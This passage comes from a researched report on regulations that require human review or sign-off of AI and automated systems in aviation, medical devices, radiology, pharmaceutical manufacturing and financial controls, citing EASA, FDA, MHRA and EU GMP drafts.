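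One level 1 example is a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial, which reached the final of a competition EASA held in September. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and that the company insists the pilot still makes the decisions. Its name, FOR-DEC AI, comes from the decision method that the two simulator pilots used to correct the wrong diversion. Such an assistant might someday provide part of the cross-check that a lone pilot lacks. To earn credit for that, its maker would have to show that it catches such errors and that pilots don't simply accept its suggestions.

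EASA's rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its AI concept paper, which gives guidance on levels 1 and 2. On November 10, 2025, it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first of two steps. The second proposal, planned for 2026, would write the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation.

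Ryan found on September 10, 2026 that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. An airline therefore could not rely on either proposal as authority to replace a pilot.

Level 3 is further from becoming law. EASA first covered it in the June 2026 draft of its concept paper, and describes that draft as exploratory. A concept paper can help a company prepare an application, but it doesn't change the two-pilot rule. Even a company with a convincing level 3 system for an airliner would need EU lawmakers to amend that rule.

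In its September paper, EASA tells other authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It says the person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override the system. The same lesson follows from the 737 MAX. EASA suggests asking applicants whether the role they expect people to play is realistic in abnormal conditions. For level 3, it also suggests asking who remains responsible for the decision.

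### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, whereas EASA has tried to write general guidance first (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA tells companies to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical functions. It limits the first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, as opposed to "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design a system must remain accountable for it.

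The leading example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins replaced a calculation that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Because the function only gives advice, its software is only level D. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk function so that they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without seriously endangering a flight.

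Collins described the network's design, the conditions in which it was supposed to work, where the training data came from and how the network was trained. It also supplied test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules and recorded the approach in an issue paper, a document for settling novel questions on a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only a small part of a larger system.

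The case shows that a neural network can get through the FAA's existing process. It provides much less evidence about AI that acts by itself, because the pilot's decision is one of the reasons the software needed so little assurance. A company may qualify for a lower software level if a pilot decides whether to act on the software's advice, but it has to assess the function again if it removes the pilot.

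### A standard that stops at level C

Both authorities took part in the committee drafting a common standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It would do for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software, and would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change afterwards. Companies also can't use it for software above level C, and EASA's initial policy excludes machine learning at those levels (A and B) too.

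The committee left human factors out of the first issue. A company could therefore follow the standard and still not know whether pilots would notice the model's mistakes. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

The standard has taken longer than planned. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. But the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how a company develops a model and too little on measuring how the finished model behaves.

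The limit at level C makes the pilot more important to AI developers than the two-pilot rule alone does. If Collins wanted its cruise function to change altitude without the pilot's approval, its engineers would have to work out what a wrong altitude could do if no pilot had considered it first. Other protections, such as air traffic control and collision avoidance, might keep the function's level low. If it still moved up to level B, the same neural network would fall outside both the new standard and EASA's initial policy.

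## When must a clinician stand behind medical software?

In aviation, software may need less assurance if a pilot decides whether to act on its advice. In US medicine, software can fall outside device regulation altogether if a clinician has this role, under the scope condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this condition to software that helps health professionals diagnose and treat patients. FDA issued it on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

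### A clinician who can review the advice

Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to independently review the basis for those recommendations, and not to rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

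Under the criterion on images and signals, a person or a medical device must interpret the raw data before the software uses it. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software may draft a report, including a recommended diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings, but it is a device if it analyses the scan to produce those findings. FDA also accepts the results of other medical devices as medical information if the user follows their labelling.

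The recommendation has to go to a human health professional, which FDA defines as an individual licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body. Software that advises patients or their families doesn't qualify, and presumably neither does software that advises another AI system.

The main change in 2026 is that FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The previous guidance, from 2022, required a list of options, and the law firm Covington writes that developers struggled to follow this where only one option made clinical sense.

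This gives developers less security than an exemption would. Covington points out that FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and merely chosen not to enforce it in these cases, so the agency could reverse that choice without going to Congress. The guidance also doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. In 2022 it based this position on the criterion about recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contained no limit based on urgency. It now relies on the criterion about independent review, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke may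 escape regulation, but it is a device if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

A new developer would struggle to get a sepsis alert such as Duke University's Sepsis Watch treated as decision support, because FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and alert a professional.

Having enough time isn't sufficient either. Another of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the clinician is under no time pressure. The software is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, describe its training and test data in enough detail, or show which variables most influenced its recommendations.

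A language model could fail for similar reasons. It can cite a guideline beside its answer, but the clinician can't be sure the answer came from the guideline. FDA's guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several methods a developer might describe. Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing how AI products could meet the criteria.

FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information. But the criterion concerns intent, so software that its maker designed and labelled for independent review presumably remains unregulated even if a hospital's doctors accept every suggestion without reading it.

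### Devices that need a reader

Software that fails the test is still legal, but its maker must meet the requirements for medical devices. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and none appears to use generative AI. Most came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, including in its intended use.

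The intended use of radiology software usually includes a human reader. FDA regulations define several classes of image software partly by what the software leaves to the clinician.

| Class of software | What the software does | What the regulation says about the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts a clinician to a scan that may be urgent | Normal reading continues for every scan, and the software can't remove any from the queue |
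| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | The software doesn't replace a qualified radiologist's review |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | Describes features of a lesion | The clinical user makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds and describes fractures, lesions or other findings | The software informs the clinician's decision and doesn't replace their judgement |
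| Retinal diagnosis | Evaluates eye images to identify disease | No reader appears in the definition |

The required evidence also involves the reader. The maker of detection software, for instance, has to show that readers perform better with the software than without it. Such a study measures the reader and the software together, so it doesn't establish how safe the software would be by itself.

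Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung nodules and now wants it to clear normal scans without a radiologist. It can't use its earlier product as the basis for a 510(k), because that product's intended use includes the radiologist's review. It would need to find an autonomous device with a similar purpose, ask FDA to create a new class, or seek full premarket approval. The radiologist's review is therefore partly a scope condition, since the company can seek to remove it through a different, much harder route.

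### The user as a safety measure

Medical device standards also rely on people in less obvious ways. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safe. If that isn't enough, they should add protective measures such as alarms or automatic cut-offs. As a last resort, they should provide safety information, such as a warning in the instructions, and training where appropriate.

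Safety information protects a patient only if the user reads it and acts on it. The standard already favours measures that don't depend on the user's behaviour by ranking safety information last. But some higher-ranked measures, such as an infusion pump's alarm, also depend on people.

If software suggested a wrong dose in one of every 1,000 orders and a clinician caught nine out of ten of these errors, one order in 10,000 would reach the patient with a wrong dose. Without the clinician, the same software would have ten times that error rate. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence that clinicians catch nine out of ten errors, just as Boeing needed evidence for its assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

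A manufacturer that wants to remove the clinician has to review each of these protections. An instruction to check that the patient's weight is in kilograms is useless if another program accepts the dose. The manufacturer could replace the instruction with a safer design, in which the software takes the weight and its unit from the patient's record and stops if either is missing.

Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, as amended in 2015, manufacturers assign software to one of three safety classes. Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers must assume the software will fail, but they may consider protections outside it, including clinical procedures. A clinician's check can therefore move software from class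 C to class A if it makes the remaining risk acceptable.

The class determines how much work the manufacturer must do. Class A software doesn't need the detailed design documents or the verification of individual units that class C software does. As with cockpit software, removing the person could require the manufacturer to do this work for a program it had already finished.

The standard requires less of the people who develop the software. The manufacturer must verify the software and record the results, but the standard doesn't specify who should do this and, unlike DO-178C, doesn't require an independent verifier. An AI agent could in principle carry out many of these tasks. The manufacturer would still have to satisfy ISO 13485, which requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk.

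### Scans that a trained person must evaluate

Some rules give the manufacturer no such choice. In Great Britain, the *Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* govern the use of ionising radiation on patients, including in X-rays and CT scans. The employer, usually a hospital, must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. An amendment in force since October 2024 defines clinical evaluation as interpreting the resulting information, "including the outcome and implications".

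The regulations count clinical evaluation as a task for an operator, who is "any person" the employer has entitled to do it. Operators must have adequate training but, unlike the people who refer patients or justify the exposure, they don't have to be registered health professionals.

The 2024 amendment also added software to the definition of equipment. An operator uses equipment to carry out a task, so it would be hard to argue that the software is itself the operator. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* concludes that software may support clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". Only a court could settle the matter, and the guidance isn't binding, but enforcement authorities may refer to it. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* likewise tells developers that only qualified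 and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation.

A hospital can't easily get around this by having someone sign the software's reports. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), professional guidance published in August, allows a person to delegate a task to another competent individual, but the person who delegates keeps the legal responsibility and must oversee, review or check the work, and sign for it. Under the guidance, signing means accepting responsibility, but a signature alone can't show how carefully the person looked at the scan.

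The mandate covers only ionising radiation, so it doesn't apply to ultrasound, MRI scans or photographs of the skin and retina, even if these are just as hard to interpret. This is probably because radiation can harm the patient, and the dose has no benefit if nobody uses the image. Software that interpreted every image reliably could make sure the images are used, but the government would have to change the regulations before a hospital could rely on it alone.

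The strictest US mandate of this kind covers breast screening. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and FDA's regulations require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. Before starting, the physician must normally have read at least 240 mammogram examinations under supervision. To remain qualified, they must read at least 960 over two years. The written report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram.

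The physician requirement is in the Act itself, so FDA can't remove it by authorising a better device. Even if a company proved that its software reads mammograms more accurately than most radiologists, a screening clinic would still need a physician for every examination unless Congress amended the law.

### Software that already decides

In other areas, FDA has allowed software to act without a clinician checking each result. The best-known example is LumineticsCore, which FDA authorised in April 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

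Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten US primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. They required in advance that the software detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the others. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images than the software received.

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them (87%) and missed 25, who needed a referral. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%) and referred 65 who didn't need it. Unlike a reader study, the trial tested the software's own decisions, and did so in the clinics where the company planned to sell it.

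An eye specialist still examines the patients the software refers, but nobody has to check a negative result, so missed cases are the main risk. Because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, the next year's test may find some of these cases in time, whereas a test a year later would be too late for a missed stroke.

The authorisation also made it easier for other companies to get clearance. FDA created the retinal class in the table above for this system, so later companies could claim equivalence to a device that already worked without a human reader. FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022 for similar uses.

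Many people with diabetes never have the recommended eye examination, so a fair comparison between AI and specialists has to include patients whom no specialist would have seen. In 2024 Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Software that misses some cases could therefore find more disease than a better examination that most patients don't attend. Garmin's Autoland benefits from a similar comparison because it is meant for emergencies in which the pilot can't land the plane.

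Automated insulin delivery goes further, since the software also gives the treatment. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, and a program adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It could change the background dose every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day, which is too often for a doctor or patient to approve each change.

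A doctor prescribes the system, and the patient usually has to enter meals, respond to alarms and take over when the sensor fails. In Baum and Laux's terms, the patient is on the loop, although they may be asleep when the system makes many of its decisions. Brown and colleagues tested a later system, Control-IQ, in 168 people with type 1 diabetes over six months. The share of time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

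Under FDA's guidance, a program that only calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient is a medical device, because it advises someone who isn't a health professional on an urgent decision. FDA allows insulin systems to act by themselves because their makers went through device regulation and tested the whole system.

### Trials of wider autonomy

Both of these uses are narrow tasks with results that doctors can measure. Renewing prescriptions is broader, because the right answer depends on the drug, the patient's other illnesses and anything that has changed since the last visit. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic questions patients and renews common prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state excluded some riskier drugs, including painkillers and treatments for attention deficit disorder.

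Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine to build up a record before the software could handle that class alone. A human prescriber had originally chosen the drug, so the pilot doesn't test whether software can start a treatment.

Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This isn't strong evidence for the pilot, since diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Even if 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be around 1%.

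The pilot relaxes state rules, but it is less clear how federal device law applies. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products that FDA's January guidance does not address.

The UK may adopt a staged approach more widely. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the country's medical device regulator, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. The commission published its recommendations a year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and strict limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice.

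The commission had earlier discussed applying this idea to AI agents. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes a proposal in minutes that agents show their ability over time before taking on more complex work, much as health professionals do. The comparison is limited because a junior doctor's supervisor knows from long experience how people learn and where they tend to go wrong, whereas a model may handle difficult cases well and then fail on one that looks easy. An update can also change a model suddenly.

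The commission therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout a product's life. It also recommends that healthcare providers, manufacturers and regulators share responsibility. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts to set out each party's duties, so that frontline staff don't bear all the responsibility after a product is installed.

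These are recommendations, and the government has promised a formal response. Adopting all of them would not be enough to let software report X-rays alone, because the radiation regulations are separate law, which the Care Quality Commission enforces in England. Under those regulations, an AI model that passed every stage of the MHRA's authorisation could still count as equipment that a trained person has to use.

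The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found broad public support for AI in healthcare provided there was meaningful human oversight, so there doesn't seem to be much public demand for removing the clinician. People may support oversight because they expect it to catch errors, but *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge initiative ai@cam, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

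### What radiologists and developers disagree about

Radiologists have been among the most cautious about autonomous AI. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous radiology AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but acknowledges that this could change and that several large UK trials are under way. It calls for evidence requirements to increase with a system's autonomy and the harm an error could do.

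The college's members worry that a tool may work less well on their local patients than on the data its maker used, or that an unannounced update may change how it behaves. They also worry about who would be liable for its mistakes. Tools that assist a radiologist raise the same concerns, but a radiologist who reads every scan at least has a chance to notice the mistakes.

Developers can reply that requiring a radiologist to read the scans removes much of the software's benefit. In the college's 2024 census, 56% of radiology departments reported that AI had no effect on their workload and 37% reported that it had increased it, so at most 7% can have seen a reduction. This is unsurprising if radiologists have to read the same scans as before and also consider the software's output. The figures don't show that autonomous tools would do better, because departments also spend time installing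 and monitoring AI, and would have to monitor an autonomous tool at least as closely.

Some developers have responded by automating only the easiest cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they show no abnormality and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Radiologists could then read fewer scans while still reading those of the patients most likely to be ill. Such software should be judged by how many of the scans it clears contain something serious, rather than by its overall accuracy.

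The industry's public response to the UK commission focused more on predictable rules than on autonomy. ABHI, the health technology trade body, welcomed regulation over a product's whole life and asked for clearer routes from approval to use. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, supported continuous monitoring because it has seen systems' performance change in routine use.

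Radiologists and developers largely agree on monitoring, but autonomy would make monitoring harder. The Royal College of Radiologists proposes a national system through which clinicians could report a tool's errors. That works while clinicians read the scans and can compare the software's findings with their own. If nobody reads the scans that the software clears, a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the patient becomes ill. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but serious misses should be rare, so the sample would have to be large to measure how often they occur.

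## What must a person check or sign when medicines are made?

A patient can't see whether a tablet contains the right dose, and drug companies can test only a sample of each batch because testing a tablet usually destroys it. Regulators therefore also control how companies make medicines, through rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). In the United States, the binding minimum is Part 211 of FDA's regulations, which dates from 1978. Part 211 requires people to check many production steps. In 2008, FDA rewrote some of these requirements so that a machine could replace one of the people.

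### Two people for one weighing

When a worker weighs out an ingredient, a second person has to examine the container to make sure that the weight and label are correct and that the company's quality unit has released the ingredient. One person then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies it. Part 211 also requires a second person to check the cleaning of major equipment and the calculation of the yield (how much product a batch gave compared with what it should have given). The batch record has to identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

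Factories were already automating such steps in the 1970s. According to Chromatography Online, FDA said in the preamble to its 1978 rules that a computerised system could replace the first person if a second person verified that the system was working properly. Companies kept asking about this, so FDA wrote its interpretation into the regulation with *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008).

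Under section 211.68(c) of eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), automated equipment can satisfy the two-person requirement for the operations it lists if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation" and the company follows the other rules in section 211.68.

The machine replaces the person who does the work, but not the person who checks it. With an automated dispenser, the checker might compare the recorded weight to the recipe and confirm that the machine reported no fault. The clause doesn't specify whether they must also repeat the weighing.

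Those other rules require a company that drops one of the two people to show that the machine works and continues to work. The company must routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme and keep records of this. Only authorised staff may change the master production records. The company must also check the computer's inputs and outputs, as often as the system's complexity and reliability warrant. If the computer makes it unnecessary to store some data, such as laboratory calculations, the company must keep a record of the program along with validation data.

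The clause is a possible model for other rules that require a human check, since few have already been revised this way. But it covers only certain production steps, and FDA declined to extend it to laboratory records. In the explanation that R&D World quotes, FDA reasoned that the machine hasn't replaced the first person in an automated test, because someone typically still starts the test and makes sure that the equipment is suitable and working. A second person then reviews the records.

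The clause also applies only when equipment performs the operation. If a worker weighs an ingredient by hand and a camera checks the result, the company still needs a second person. This limit matters for AI because companies often want to use it as the checker. An older compliance guide, FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing*, is more open to this use. It covers cases in which the "person" who performs, supervises or checks a step is a computer. The question in those cases is whether the computer looks for the same things as a human would, at least as accurately. But a guide can't override the regulation, which now requires companies to identify the person who checked the machine.

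EU guidelines already allow software to check a person's work in one task. When a worker enters critical data by hand, the 2011 version of Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guidelines requires a check by either a second operator or "validated electronic means".

### A human in the quality unit

The company's quality control unit makes other decisions. It approves or rejects ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, and the procedures and specifications that affect their quality. It also reviews production records for errors. FDA defines the unit as any person or part of the organisation that the company gives these duties, so the definition doesn't expressly require a human to make these decisions.

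In April 2026 FDA made clear that it expects a person to review manufacturing documents written by AI. Its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a small Michigan company that had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA found that the company had broken the rule on quality unit approval by failing to review these documents. If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear the output. Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a GMP violation.

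The letter doesn't have the force of a regulation, and it concerns an extreme case. The inspector also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter therefore says little about how a competent manufacturer might use AI.

The case shows a weakness in relying on review. The company hadn't validated its manufacturing process before selling its products. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent never mentioned it. A reviewer who knew no more than the company's management could have read every document and still missed the omission. The human review FDA wants therefore depends on a separate requirement in Part 211, that staff have the education, training or experience for their tasks.

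### Could software sign?

The device rules discussed earlier accept electronic signatures but don't specify whether the signer must be a person. Part 11 of FDA's regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), nearly settles this. It defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and the company must verify that individual's identity before assigning it. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

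US drug law defines "person" to include companies, but Part 11 uses the narrower word "individual", which almost certainly means a human being, so an AI agent could not have its own signature. An employee could not lend it a password either, because only the genuine owner may use a password-based signature. The company also needs written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their signatures, and a signer may be personally liable.

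Software can still do much of the surrounding work, such as filling in a record, checking that nothing is missing and sending it to the right person. *The Risk-Based Electronic Signature Decision Framework* points out that Part 11 creates no new duty to sign and applies only where another FDA rule already requires a signature. If a rule requires only a record that something happened, an automatic log may be enough.

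Part 11 does little to ensure that the signer pays attention. Someone who signs once with a username and password can sign later records with the password alone, as long as they stay logged in. In a few minutes, they could approve 200 records that an AI system had prepared, and every signature would meet the technical requirements.

### The Qualified Person

Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. Before each batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. A Qualified Person normally needs a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting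 their duties.

Annex 16 of the GMP guidelines lets the Qualified Person rely on trained colleagues for some of the underlying work, such as making sure that all the tests are complete and that someone has investigated any departures from procedure. Software could presumably help with many of these tasks. The Qualified Person still has to certify the batch, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 says that a computer system for recording certification should allow only Qualified Persons to certify a batch.

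In Baum and Laux's terms, the Qualified Person is a gate, and the requirement is a binding mandate. As with mammograms in the US, better software would not be enough to remove the person. EU lawmakers would first have to amend the directive.

### Which AI models the EU would allow

The EU is also preparing its first GMP guidelines on AI. From July 7 to October 7, 2025, it consulted on a new Annex 22 on AI and on revisions to Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted both texts in cooperation with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The drafts mostly use "should", which carries more weight here than in FDA guidance because EU law requires manufacturers to comply with GMP guidelines.

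PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical applications, which it defines as those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models used in these applications should be static, meaning they don't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical work. They may use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable, an arrangement the draft calls a human in the loop.

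A neural network that inspects vials for glass particles could therefore qualify, and if the company tested it fully, the draft wouldn't require a person to recheck each vial. But a company that wanted a language model to decide whether a batch was safe could not satisfy the draft by adding a human reviewer.

Any model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well its people perform. Suppose it puts particles into 100 vials and its inspectors find 80 of the vials. Their true detection rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so a model that found 82 might still be worse than the inspectors. The company would need about 1,500 defective vials to estimate the inspectors' rate to within two percentage points. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that most organisations have never measured the error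 rate of the human processes they want to automate.

The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* similarly says that replacing a manual operation with any computer system should not increase the overall risk. It also says that people not directly involved in the work should review the audit trails, which are automatic logs of who changed which data. They should normally finish before the company releases the batch, and companies may use tools to help. The draft allows alternative practices if a company can prove that they give at least the same level of control, so a company might try to argue that software reviews the logs better than a colleague does.

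### Testing the reviewer

Annex 22 treats the human reviewer as a part of the process that can fail. If a human operator makes the decision and a model's output is only advice, the company may test the model less thoroughly. It should then describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the operator's training and whether they perform consistently, "like any other manual process". Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output.

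The draft doesn't specify how to measure an operator's performance or what score is good enough. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can find specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A pass would apply only to that person using that version of the system for that task. Drapeau compares this to a test that makers of sterile drugs already run, in which workers follow the normal filling process but replace the medicine with a liquid that supports microbial growth. If microbes grow, the combination of people, procedures and equipment has failed.

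Even a good reviewer may miss an error that isn't visible in any single output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded the risk of departures from normal procedure. The quality team approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable. When they compared several months of results, they noticed that one site never received a high grade. The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it graded the risk as low or medium, and some of those grades should have been high.

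In this case, people had reviewed every output, the most demanding form of review in the draft, but they needed a comparison across sites. The draft does ask companies to monitor whether a model's inputs still resemble those it was designed for, and this monitoring might have exposed the problem earlier.

### What the industry wants to change

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to let companies use generative AI and models that keep learning in critical work if a risk assessment justifies it. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical ones, and pointed out that the draft doesn't define "direct impact". If a language model summarises an investigation into a faulty batch and the Qualified Person reads the summary before certifying, a company might argue that this human review makes the model's impact indirect, and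 so permits a use that would otherwise be prohibited.

ISPE also considers the clause on reviewing every output too prescriptive. It prefers automated monitoring that flags anomalies for an expert. The success of this approach depends on what the monitoring looks for. In Bhandari's example, comparing the sites' averages should have revealed the problem, but checking for strange individual grades probably would not have.

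The requirement for identical outputs has also attracted criticism. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether regulators are holding AI to the same standard as people, whose decisions also vary. Drapeau agrees that variation alone isn't a good reason to exclude a model, since drug companies validate variable biological tests every day, but sees greater difficulties with language models from outside suppliers. A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen, and the supplier may change the model without telling the company. The model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer, and a statement can be false even when the model assigns its words a high probability.

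EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that it had received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, and it is reconsidering the ban on generative AI. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1 to discuss possible safeguards. It asked experts what human oversight is still needed once technical safeguards are in place, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for AI under any combination of safeguards and oversight. The speakers for all six topics in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) came from industry associations, but the drafting group reviewed their contributions in a closed session the next day.

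Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026. EMA's inspectors had planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, and their June minutes (EMA, 2026) gave early 2027 as the expected publication date. Even if the final version allows language models in critical work, a Qualified Person will still have to certify each batch, because that duty comes from the directive and an annex to the guidelines can't remove it.

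## What must a person approve in financial software and controls?

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must certify the whole set of controls meant to keep its accounts accurate, whereas an EU drug maker's Qualified Person certifies one batch at a time. Congress imposed the executives' duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, both executives must certify for each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, know of no material untruth in it, are responsible for the company's internal controls, and have evaluated those controls. Under section 404, management must also assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them.

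The Act therefore requires human signatures, but it doesn't require anyone to read code or approve a particular software change. Many listed companies still require someone other than the programmer to approve every change to their financial systems, mainly because of how auditors test controls.

### From the executive's signature to a software change

Auditors follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are gaps in the controls that create a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

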